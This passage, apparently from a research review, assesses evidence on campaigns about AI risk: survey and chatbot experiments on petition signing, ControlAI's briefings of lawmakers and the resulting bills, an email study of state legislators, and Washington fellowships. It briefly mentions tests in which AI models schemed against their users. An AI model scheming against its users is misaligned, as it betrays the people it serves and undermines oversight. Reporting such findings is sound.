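Two of the three statements reduced people's willingness to sign, consistent with the paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*. The pessimistic statement, which most resembles what campaigners for stricter rules say, had an estimated effect of +0.8 points, with a 95% range from about −1.7 to +3.3. A modest gain is as compatible with the data as no change.

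Willingness to sign was about 4 points higher after the pessimistic statement than after either of the others, a difference unlikely to be due to chance in groups of around 2,700. A more accurate title would state that reassuring or evenly balanced speeches reduce mobilisation, while a pessimistic one leaves it roughly unchanged.

Support fell more for some of the three petitions than for others. After the optimistic statement, willingness to sign the pessimistic petition fell by 2.3 points, while the optimistic petition gained nothing. That outcome could suit a politician who wanted light rules, because laws are unlikely to pass without public demand. The balanced statement mainly reduced support for the optimistic petition, by 3.4 points, so it would have done little harm to a campaign for stricter rules.

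Another possible explanation, unrelated to politics, is fatigue from the comprehension test, which only people who read a statement had to pass. Some who struggled with it may have been less inclined to look at petitions. If fatigue lowered signing after every statement, the pessimistic statement may have raised it by enough to cancel out the effect. Battiston and colleagues could have checked this by giving the control group an unrelated text with its own test.

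The researchers report that the falls in willingness to sign roughly doubled among people who made fewer than three mistakes in the test, and suggest that their main results may understate the true effect. But this comparison probably excludes careless people from the groups that read a statement while keeping them in the control group. If careless people are more likely to say they will sign, excluding them from only those groups explains part of the larger falls.

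Both falls in willingness to sign were statistically significant only in the United States, where each was 5.1 points. The estimated falls in Germany and Italy were smaller, but Battiston and colleagues found no significant difference between the three countries. The fall came from people who had expressed no clear view on AI and jobs when the survey began, nearly three in ten of the sample. That group has probably shrunk since 2024, as AI has become a subject of election advertising and local disputes, so a politician giving the same speech now might deter fewer people from signing.

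People over 65 responded differently. After the pessimistic statement, they were 6.7 points more willing to sign a petition and 7.7 points more willing to choose the pessimistic one. The researchers examined a dozen subgroups, which makes some false positives likely, but the 7.7-point rise remains statistically significant after correcting for that many tests. Most people that age have no job to lose, so their reaction fits the paper's broader interpretation that people were thinking about society rather than their own prospects.

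### What people said and what they did

Across the whole experiment, almost 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% (320 people) did. That is about one in fifteen of those who said they would.

Part of that gap comes from the study's design. The researchers wanted to show the Change.org link straight after the question, but the polling company did not allow it, so participants reached it only on the final screen. They also had to leave a paid survey and sign publicly. Some probably never intended to sign and said yes because saying so took no effort.

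The people who signed a petition had different preferences from the larger group who said they would. The balanced petition received 52% of the actual signatures, the pessimistic one 36% and the optimistic one 12%. Stated support in the control group was spread much more evenly, at 16%, 17% and 12% of participants respectively. A campaign that relied on stated willingness would have underestimated the appeal of the balanced petition.

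The researchers could not match signatures on Change.org to the statement each person had read, so the 3.0-point and 3.5-point falls are changes in what people said they would do. Nobody knows whether any of the speeches changed the number of real signatures.

Battiston and colleagues calculate that a 3% signing rate across the US population would mean 6.8 million signatures. That assumes every adult would get the same payment, quarter of an hour of questions about AI and direct link to the petition as their participants, which no campaign can offer to a whole country.

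### Two months later

In December 2024 and January 2025, the team resurveyed 2,991 of the participants. They found no difference between the groups in demand for intervention or in support for any of the policies, so the 6.7-point rise had apparently disappeared.

The effect of the pessimistic statement may not have disappeared completely. If people from each group returned in proportion, the margin of error on a comparison with the control group would have been nearly 5 points. The second survey would probably have detected the full effect, but it could easily have missed an effect half that size. Events between the surveys, including Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government, may also have outweighed whatever people remembered of a fictional speech.

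Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Hou and colleagues report a later survey, so their effects may have faded too.

### One reading and a long campaign

An experiment with one short text may understate what a campaign can do over several years, because people hear a campaign's argument repeatedly and from different sources, such as a newspaper, a relative and a candidate. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) describe a common assumption among researchers and pundits that the effect of one exposure to partisan media fades while the effects of many exposures add up. If this holds for AI, a campaign could use repetition to sustain an effect that disappears within two months of a single reading.

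Repetition can also backfire. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly showed 845 people messages about climate change. Those who already trusted scientific authority found the messages easier to read each time and became more supportive of action. Those who distrusted it found them more tiring and became less supportive. Warnings about AI also often rely on the authority of eminent scientists, so repeating these warnings for years might widen a division without raising average support.

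The same experiments may overstate a campaign's effect, because they force people to pay attention. Most people who come across a political message scroll past it. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that a message's impact on a population depends on both how many people see it and how much it persuades each of them. Suppose the pessimistic speech raises demand for intervention by 6.7 points among people who read it carefully, and 5% of voters do so. The change among all voters is then 0.05 × 6.7, or about a third of a point, which is too small for an ordinary poll to detect. Doubling the audience would increase this change as much as doubling the speech's persuasiveness, and is probably easier.

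Participants in these experiments also heard from one side at a time. In an actual campaign, people who hear a speech about lost jobs soon hear another about new industries. The balanced statement comes closest to that situation, although a single politician makes both arguments. After reading it, more people wanted politicians to act, but fewer were willing to sign.

### Changing minds and collecting signatures

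*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether a change in opinion normally leads to a change in behaviour. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, chatbots tried to persuade people to sign one of ten real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and farm animals. One petition opposed facial recognition, but none concerned the risks of advanced AI. The control group talked to a chatbot about a neutral topic, such as recycling, so that both groups had made a similar effort before being asked to sign.

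Here the researchers counted only people who entered their name and email address and completed the petition. The persuasive conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. These effects are far larger than the changes in willingness to sign that Battiston and colleagues measured. The set-up helps explain the difference, because the chatbot argued with each person individually and asked for a specific act moments before the petition appeared.

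The team varied the chatbot and its instructions, and compared how much each version changed opinions with how much it increased petition signing. The correlation between the two was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across 8 in the second (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change people's opinion of a petition, but in the second experiment it was the least effective way to get them to sign, raising signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and a mixture of all the techniques raised it by 23.7.

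These correlations are imprecise because there are so few versions to compare. A correlation of 0.05 across 15 versions is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.5, so a moderate link could exist. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, so there was little variation for opinions to predict. The results support Hackenburg and colleagues' claim that tests of opinion are a poor substitute for tests of behaviour better than they would support a claim that the two are unrelated.

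In an exploratory analysis, they also found that the conversations changed opinions mainly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, and increased signing mainly among those who had. If AI campaigns work similarly, an organisation could add thousands of names to a petition without persuading anyone new, or persuade many people without gaining signatures. In Battiston and colleagues' control group, 64% already wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, so a campaign that needed signatures could have started with them.

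## Briefing lawmakers: ControlAI in Britain and an email experiment in the United States

Since September 2024, ControlAI's staff have met British politicians one at a time, told them that AI could cause human extinction, and asked them to sign a public statement. Unlike members of the public, lawmakers who sign can question ministers, speak in debates and propose changes to bills.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is ControlAI's only publicly named funder, according to a journalist quoted in *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026), a hostile article on the conservative American site RedState. Tallinn also led an early funding round at Anthropic. RedState treats that connection as suspicious, but a ban on superintelligence would probably reduce the value of any Anthropic shares he still holds.

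### From a cold email to a signature

García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with British parliamentarians, described her method in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (May 2025). She had no contacts in Parliament when she began. She first looked for politicians with a known interest in AI, but this was slow and reached few people. Writing to politicians without an introduction worked better than she had expected. Most MPs have three to five staff and some peers have none, so many welcomed a free explanation of the subject. When politicians didn't reply, she wrote again, and she reports that some thanked her for persisting.

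The meeting lasts about 45 minutes and usually includes two people from ControlAI. García Martínez advises against opening with "AI poses an extinction risk", because the listener will ask how, and a campaigner has little authority to answer. She opens with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and hands over the list of signatories. Politicians read the names, and some remark that even Bill Gates signed. If they suspect the chief executives on the list of exaggerating to attract investors, she points to Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about the risks, and to employees who risked losing valuable shares by speaking out.

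She then explains how companies make AI, using the phrase "grown, not built", and describes tests in which models schemed against their users. She compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must first show that they are safe. She also brings press cuttings and a YouGov poll, run with ControlAI, in which 87% of the British public supported requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release.

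ControlAI then asks lawmakers to sign a statement of three short paragraphs. In the first, signatories say that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and chief executives have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. In the second, they welcome specialised AI and warn that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". In the third, they ask Britain to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

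Politicians who sign the statement commit to less than ControlAI wants. Its first paragraph is true whether or not the experts are right. In the third, signatories ask the government to keep a promise it had already made, and the statement does not mention a ban. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez says her team began to argue for a ban later, as politicians came to understand the problem.

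At the end of a meeting, she asks which colleagues might be interested and asks for an introduction to any she can't reach herself. Staff then encourage signatories to make a public statement and to raise the subject in Parliament.

ControlAI raises extinction with politicians first, whereas most lobbyists would start with a milder message and work up. *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* defends this approach, arguing that policy organisations should make sure politicians have heard about extinction before considering practical compromises.

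### What the staff say worked and failed

García Martínez's second account covers more than 150 meetings between September 2024 and February 2026. Of these, 140 were first briefings, and in 14 of those she met only a politician's staff. MPs made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%.

Early on, several staffers and MPs told her that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". She kept the word, and more than 100 parliamentarians signed. ControlAI did not try a milder statement on a comparable group, so it is unclear whether one would have attracted more names or fewer. She expected Labour and Conservative politicians to react differently, but found that party mattered less than personal background, such as having worked on environmental problems or having a child in the technology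 industry.

Other things went badly. One parliamentarian interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?", and she now mentions possible next steps much earlier. Jargon confused people. One staffer thought ChatGPT was useful only for mediocre chicken recipes. Another listener assumed that a company's board would stop any dangerous project, and she learned to ask questions that would reveal such beliefs. Some politicians argued that a country unable to remove videos of suicides from the internet could not hope to control something more powerful. On one busy day she declined an MP's offer of coffee to save time. A colleague told her afterwards that rushing makes it harder to build a relationship, and she now recommends accepting such offers.

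These recollections come from the person who gave the briefings, so they are better evidence of what puzzled politicians than of what persuaded them. She notes that parliamentarians are too polite to say a meeting wasted their time, so she judges a meeting by what they do next.

### Why 125 signatures from 160 meetings is not a persuasion rate

By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories, with 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings. These figures come from an evaluation published in June 2026 by lgonza and a co-author, both members of the volunteer group Torchbearer Community.

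ControlAI had 125 signatories and 160 meetings, but the ratio of the two, 78%, is not the share of people it persuaded. Some signatories signed without a briefing, either by email or in the room before the meeting started. Some meetings were second meetings, and others involved only staff.

lgonza gives a more useful figure. Among politicians who did not already support the campaign, about 48.5% signed after a meeting. Even if all 160 meetings had been with a different unconvinced politician, that rate would have produced fewer than 80 signatures, so at least 45 or so probably came by another route. lgonza attributes only five to ten to emails from constituents, who had sent more than 10,000. Many of the others may have come through colleagues, since García Martínez says that existing supporters began making introductions once there were 40 or 50 of them.

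Her account of faster growth fits 2025 but not 2026. By mid-May 2025 she had met about 70 politicians, and a third of them, roughly 25, had signed. The total passed 100 in December, a gain of about 11 a month. It then took five months to reach 125, or about five a month. At the end of July, Ahmed (2026) still put the total at "more than 125" in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* The politicians who were easiest to persuade may have signed first, or the staff may have turned to legislation.

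The 48.5% success rate also excludes lawmakers who never agreed to a meeting. ControlAI's founder Andrea Miotti, posting as Andrea (2026), wrote that the British campaign started with cold outreach to all lawmakers. Westminster has about 1,400 of them, so around 1,300 had not signed by May. Neither ControlAI's accounts nor lgonza's evaluation shows how many of these ignored the emails, refused a meeting, or heard the case and declined. The last group must be slightly larger than the group the briefings won over, because the success rate was just under half. It would be useful to know why they declined and whether they differed from the politicians who signed.

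ControlAI could measure the effect of its briefings with little extra work. It could invite a random half of the lawmakers it has not yet met and invite the rest six months later. It could then use the official record of debates, which is public and searchable, to compare how often each half raised superintelligence in Parliament during those six months.

### Officials who changed their minds without a briefing

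Some of ControlAI's signatories might have reached the same view by themselves. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how quickly politicians' opinions can change. The four researchers, three of whom are affiliated with GovAI, surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in the spring of 2022, and 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT.

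| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI should be regulated: all | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect by 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect by 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

The 18-point rise in support for regulation happened across the country in a single year. Its margin of error is about 6 points either way, so chance does not explain it. The open letters of spring 2023 may have contributed, but nobody had briefed these officials one by one. British politicians saw a similar series of news stories during ControlAI's campaign, and García Martínez herself says that sexualised deepfakes led some of them to ask whether existing law was adequate.

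The officials' answers also support her belief that politicians lack information. Across both years, 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, against 30% who felt well enough informed. García Martínez estimated that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. Even so, 72% of the officials wanted rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair, 80% wanted stricter data privacy, and 58% rejected a universal basic income. Most of these local officials did not expect to make any decisions about AI soon, so they could favour regulation without having to write it.

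### A comparison with eight other campaigns

lgonza's evaluation compares ControlAI with eight British campaigns, chosen to differ in size, method and subject. All were well known and fairly successful. For each, the evaluators recorded how many people had signed up, how long that took, how many staff worked on Parliament and what advantages the campaign had at the start, such as famous supporters or founders with political contacts.

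They found ControlAI at or near the top for both speed and efficiency, and noted that it began with none of the six advantages they looked for. They concluded that giving it more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence.

The table gives the evaluators' figures for ControlAI and its three closest rivals, with a row for ControlAI's Westminster signatories alone. The last column shows the yearly rate divided by the number of staff, using the full range where the evaluators gave one.

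| Campaign | Signatories | Period | Per year | Parliamentary staff | Per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, all | 125 | 16 months | 94 | 3 | 31 |
| ControlAI, Westminster only | 93 | 16 months | 70 | 3 | 23 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature) | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 | 6–12 |

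The other three campaigns counted only members of the Westminster Parliament, and on that basis ControlAI recruited more slowly than the People's Pledge. The gap is wider for MPs alone, since the People's Pledge recruited 87 in a year and ControlAI about 35 a year. Whether ControlAI was more efficient than Zero Hour depends on whether Zero Hour had one or two people working on Parliament, which the evaluators did not know.

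The overall rate also depends on the starting date. The evaluation begins in December 2024, but García Martínez writes that in September her team was already briefing parliamentarians and asking them to sign. Over 20 months instead of 16, the rate falls from 94 a year to 75. That is still quick for a small organisation with no contacts, working on a subject few politicians had heard of.

It is also hard to say which campaign asked for the most. The evaluators rate ControlAI's request as demanding and the People's Pledge's as moderate. But in October 2011, 81 Conservative MPs defied their party's instructions by voting for a referendum, whereas a Labour MP who signed ControlAI's statement was asking a Labour government to keep its promise. The novelty of the subject, which lgonza treats purely as a handicap, can also help a campaign, because politicians risk less by taking a position before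 their parties have settled on one.

Torchbearer Community has reasons to want a favourable result. ControlAI staff helped found it and are members, and ControlAI commented on a draft of the evaluation. Torchbearer Community also lists 140,000 messages sent to lawmakers "along with ControlAI" among its own achievements. The evaluators disclosed the main connections and published their work so that others could criticise it, but by 9 June nobody had commented on it in the forum where it appeared.

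They also examined who was lobbying the government on the other side. Official disclosures from late 2024 to the end of 2025 record at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the AI industry, compared with about one for ControlAI. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, more than the 28 for everyone outside the industry combined. Like the count of ControlAI's 160 briefings, these totals measure access, not what the companies asked for or whether they got it.

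Two of the campaigns in the comparison changed the country's laws or constitution. The Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act of 2008, and the People's Pledge contributed to the referendum on leaving the European Union. Both had the support of many voters as well as signatures from MPs.

### From signatures to law

ControlAI's supporters have used their positions in Parliament to press its case. In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates in which members raised the threat from superintelligence, one of them about an international moratorium. Former ministers and MPs have been prominent in the campaign, including Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the Lords, whom Ahmed described as "leading the charge". Berger told him that success would mean official recognition of superintelligence as a security threat and serious investment in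 Britain's own AI industry. ControlAI does not campaign for that investment, so even a leading supporter may have reasons for signing that differ from ControlAI's.

On 18 March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors from three parties proposed an amendment, NC12, to the government's cybersecurity bill. ControlAI had helped to draft the amendment, which would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened large-scale loss of life, serious damage to national security or the failure of critical infrastructure. It would also have required the minister to report on the causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence.

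The Commons had not considered NC12 when lgonza's evaluation appeared in June. The government later rejected a "kill switch" for AI, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. The same article describes a later bill as arguably Britain's most significant legislative move on AI safety so far, which suggests that NC12 did not become law.

That later bill was the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI wrote and Sobel introduced in September. It would make developing superintelligence a crime, let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", and require ministers to seek a worldwide ban. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or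 render ineffective relevant human authorities". The definition avoids having to measure intelligence, but a narrow hacking tool that disabled a government department might meet it, and a developer might not know that a new model met it until after training.

Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, one brought by an individual MP rather than the government. Such bills very rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* points out. More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support it, and the government replied that it was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). Because the letter asked for a ban, it is a better measure of support for one than the 125 signatures. Parliament was due to debate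 the bill on 13 November, but without government support it had little prospect of going further.

As of 2 December 2026, the government had not committed to a bill covering the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described ministers as struggling to agree on how far rules should go. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that ministers want international agreement first and dedicated legislation at home afterwards. The call for binding regulation in the third paragraph of ControlAI's statement therefore remains unmet.

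Burnham's own language did change. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that the world was at a "tipping point" and that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the compact would rest on four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI from people who would misuse it. He will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI, but none of these measures would ban superintelligence.

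ControlAI briefed the prime minister's office before May 2026, but Andy Burnham did not take over as prime minister until July. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times as saying that AI then seemed "largely peripheral" to him. It also cites the writer Tom Ough, who credits two events with changing that. One was a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, in which Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools. The other was a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, warning that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it.

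Some safety advocates would prefer campaigners to build support for the institute and for better testing rather than call for a ban. If Ough is right, November's events support their strategy, because a warning from government scientists swayed a prime minister after 125 signatures had failed to. But Burnham's speech is also consistent with a reply ControlAI could make, that two years of briefings had made the warning easier to believe.

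### Canada, Germany and the United States

ControlAI has used the same method abroad. By March 2026, Andrea wrote, its staff had briefed 279 lawmakers in all. One employee in Canada met about 100 in nine months, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. The witnesses included ControlAI staff and the heads of MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, so the hearings let campaigners make their case but are weak evidence of what Canadian lawmakers concluded. ControlAI also has one employee in Germany, where its work is at an early stage.

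In the United States, ControlAI says it has briefed "over 100 members of Congress and staff". lgonza's evaluation counts 18 members of Congress and, separately, staff from more than 90 offices. Staff don't vote on legislation, though briefing them can still matter a great deal.

ControlAI also advised on the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and halt other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison and courts could dissolve companies, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. A milder, bipartisan bill would require AI companies to be able to shut their systems down. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Representative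 Ted Lieu's office, lists ControlAI as a supporter. Lieu had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement in May 2023, more than a year before ControlAI began its briefings, so ControlAI did not have to persuade him.

### Emailing stories and expert information to state legislators

ControlAI has never randomly chosen which lawmakers to brief, but two American political scientists, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, randomised their contact with lawmakers in a field experiment published in the *Policy Studies Journal* in 2023. They emailed several thousand US state legislators about AI policy, sending some a story and others expert information. They then recorded who clicked on links to further material and who registered for a webinar.

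State legislatures suit this kind of study because they have about 7,400 members between them. If researchers sent each of two messages to 2,500 legislators and about a tenth of each group clicked, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points. In Congress, each group could have only about 267 people, and the margin would be about 5 points, too wide to distinguish a good email from a mediocre one.

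Schiff and Schiff found that stories engaged legislators about as well as expert information did. Many policy organisations therefore seem wrong to assume that politicians want facts and figures on a technical subject, at least when the aim is to get their attention. ControlAI begins its meetings with a list of eminent names, and an account of one incident might hold a politician's attention equally well. However, the experiment tested emails, which compete with hundreds of others, while a politician in a meeting has already agreed to listen.

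The researchers sent their emails before the release of ChatGPT, when AI was unfamiliar to most state legislators. Stories may have worked because they explained why the technology mattered. Legislators who now receive letters from constituents about chatbots and data centres might respond more to precise information about what a bill would do.

A click is also weak evidence that a legislator agrees with the email. An aide may have clicked, and some email systems open links automatically to check for viruses. Random assignment deals with part of this problem, since aides and virus checkers should be equally common in every group. But legislators who oppose AI regulation also have good reason to read what its supporters send. Registering for a webinar takes more effort and shows more interest, but opponents can register too, and some who register won't attend.

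An email experiment leaves out the pressures of voting on a bill. A legislator has to consider the specific text, the wishes of party leaders, the objections of local employers and the bill's other drawbacks. Most bills never reach a vote because a committee chair declines to schedule them. To find out whether the emails affected legislation, researchers would have to follow both groups of legislators for several years and compare the bills they sponsored and the votes they cast. They would probably detect only a very large effect, since few legislators sponsor an AI bill in a given year.

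## Former officials and fellows as advocates in Washington

ControlAI's García Martínez began briefing British politicians without any contacts in Parliament, and former ministers and MPs such as Lord Browne and Luciana Berger became prominent in the campaign later. Several American groups instead start by hiring people who have already served in Congress or a federal agency, or by paying for specialists to work there.

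### What people learn in government

Newcomers often misjudge who has power in Congress. When Victoria Houed took up a technology fellowship in the office of the Speaker of the House, she knew Congress only from the news, where the loudest politicians got the attention. According to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026), she found that leadership posts, committee seats and length of service mattered more than good ideas.

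People who have worked in government also know when to act. Congress passes a defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, every year, so experienced staff try to attach other measures to it. Kumar Garg, a former Obama White House official, says in *Doing Big Things in Policy* that learning how to do this takes time. In 2025, senators added Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act to their version of the bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The measure would have given American buyers of advanced chips priority over foreign ones, but Congress left it out of the final act.

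Personal access is easier to observe. Jeff Alstott worked in the Biden White House before moving to RAND, a large research institute. Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) that Alstott had written in April that year that he had shared a proposal for licensing advanced AI with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. In September he testified to a Senate panel, and Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Alstott's White House experience may not explain this access, since a RAND scientist without it might have got the same hearing.

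Such contacts are also easily lost, because a successor can't simply take over a departing lobbyist's friendships. The Center for AI Policy lobbied Congress for safety laws. When it was running out of money, its director, Jason Green-Lowe, warned donors that closing it would damage its relationships in Congress, though he was asking them for funds at the time.

Outsiders find it harder to gain credibility with one party. Humans First, a campaign aimed at Trump supporters, grew out of a project by the Center for AI Safety, with early money from Open Philanthropy. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*, one activist said the idea was good in theory but "just wasn't going to work" because left and right operate so differently. The same newspaper's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* uses the Democratic backgrounds of several staff at Encode, which is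 officially nonpartisan, to cast doubt on its work in Republican states. Having a former Republican congressman as an advocate helps counter that kind of attack.

Government experience also teaches people what an office can do. Lars Erik Schonander briefed congressional staff for a think tank before he had worked in Congress, and told Roll Call that this "felt odd". He then spent a year on a fellowship with the Senate Small Business Committee, where he helped draft proposals for renewing a research-funding programme. The committee could act on these proposals because it was already responsible for the programme.

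### Americans for Responsible Innovation and Public First

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma who later held senior posts at the Pentagon, founded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in late 2023 with the technology entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend. ARI is a 501(c)(4) that lobbies for AI rules. In *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*, it names its main supporters, including the Omidyar Network, Inclusive Abundance Action, ARI's founders, and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). ARI refuses money from for-profit corporations and from outside the United States.

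Staff at Americans for Responsible Innovation have worked for both parties. Its *Team* page lists Doug Calidas, a former chief of staff to the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar, and Mitch Kominsky, who advised the Republican senator John Barrasso on technology. The policy director, Rachel Hovde, was a senior adviser at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. She should know which changes to chip export rules the agency can make by itself and which need a new law.

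Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has a small lobbying budget by industry standards. In October 2024 it declared $230,000 in lobbying expenses for one quarter, or about $920,000 a year at that rate (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2024). According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, Google $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic $6 million between them. These totals cover many subjects besides AI, so they overstate the gap in AI lobbying.

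Public First is separate from ARI. Carson founded it in 2025 with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah who is not on ARI's staff list. ARI has its own political action committee, ARI PAC (2026), but Carson and Stewart back candidates mainly through Public First. Anthropic pledged its $20 million in February 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) described Public First as a growing challenge to Leading the Future.

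Carson therefore leads one organisation that refuses company money and another that has accepted a large sum from an AI developer. ARI had been arguing for AI rules for two years before the pledge, so the money is unlikely to be the reason for its general position. It could still make Carson slower to criticise Anthropic. One way to check would be to compare what ARI said before and after February 2026 on questions where Anthropic's commercial interests conflict with stricter rules.

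### How Horizon places its fellows

Congress once had its own technical advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote some 750 reports before Congress abolished it in the 1990s. Transformer reports that the office cost $22 million a year when it closed. Outside organisations now pay for some of the missing expertise by placing fellows in congressional offices.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that grew out of a 2022 pilot, recruits specialists, mostly in AI or biotechnology, and trains them part-time for about ten weeks. Fellows and host organisations then interview each other, and if both agree, Horizon pays the fellow to work there full-time for one or two years. Hosts include think tanks, congressional offices and federal agencies. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Horizon's director, Remco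 Zwetsloot, said he didn't want to pay so much that he attracted people who would later refuse a government salary.

Most fellows then earned $105,000 a year. By 2026 the standard salary was $130,000, and senior fellows received at least $190,000, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Senior fellows were therefore paid more than members of Congress, who earn $174,000.

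The Horizon Institute for Public Service says in a job advertisement that it has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and another 35 in 2026. The Washington Examiner counted nine in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which suggests that most fellows worked elsewhere. Horizon also says that a large majority of former fellows stay in policy or public service, but it gives no percentage. The Senate Commerce Committee, for example, later hired the fellow it had hosted.

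Open Philanthropy, which is funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, incubated the programme with almost $3 million. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable in 2024. Both manage charitable accounts for private donors, so the filings don't show whose money it was.

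Other fellowships have made different choices about funding. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists in government for 50 years. In 2023 it added six AI fellows after a suggestion from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive then advising both Microsoft and OpenAI. Bordelon (2023), in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, found that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had supplied about 35% of the money. Horizon contributed $150,000. TechCongress, which funded Houed, started with money from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman but later stopped taking corporate donations.

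| | Horizon | TechCongress | AAAS AI fellows, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows placed | More than 80 since 2022 | 140 since 2016 | 6 |
| Funders | Open Philanthropy at first, then a wider group | Hoffman at first, then foundations such as Knight and Ford | Five AI companies (35%), foundations, non-profits and individuals |
| Safeguard | Refuses donors who want specific policy outcomes | Takes no corporate money | Companies have no say over fellows or offices |
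| Subject | Mostly AI and biotechnology | Technology in general | AI |

TechCongress treats it as a warning sign if an applicant wants to work only on AI. Its founder, Travis Moore, told Roll Call that about two-thirds of its former fellows have moved into public service or non-profits. Houed, for example, went on to work on AI policy at the Commerce Department. Moore had also told Bordelon that two-thirds of fellows wanted to stay in Congress, but just under a third could, because offices lacked the money to keep them. Kevin Kosar, a specialist on Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, complained that fellows leave too soon for lawmakers to build lasting expertise.

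### Did donors' money tilt policy towards extinction risk?

Criticism of Horizon began with a Politico article in October 2023. The three senators working most closely with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow. Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for developers of advanced AI, also had a Horizon fellow, who had come directly from OpenAI.

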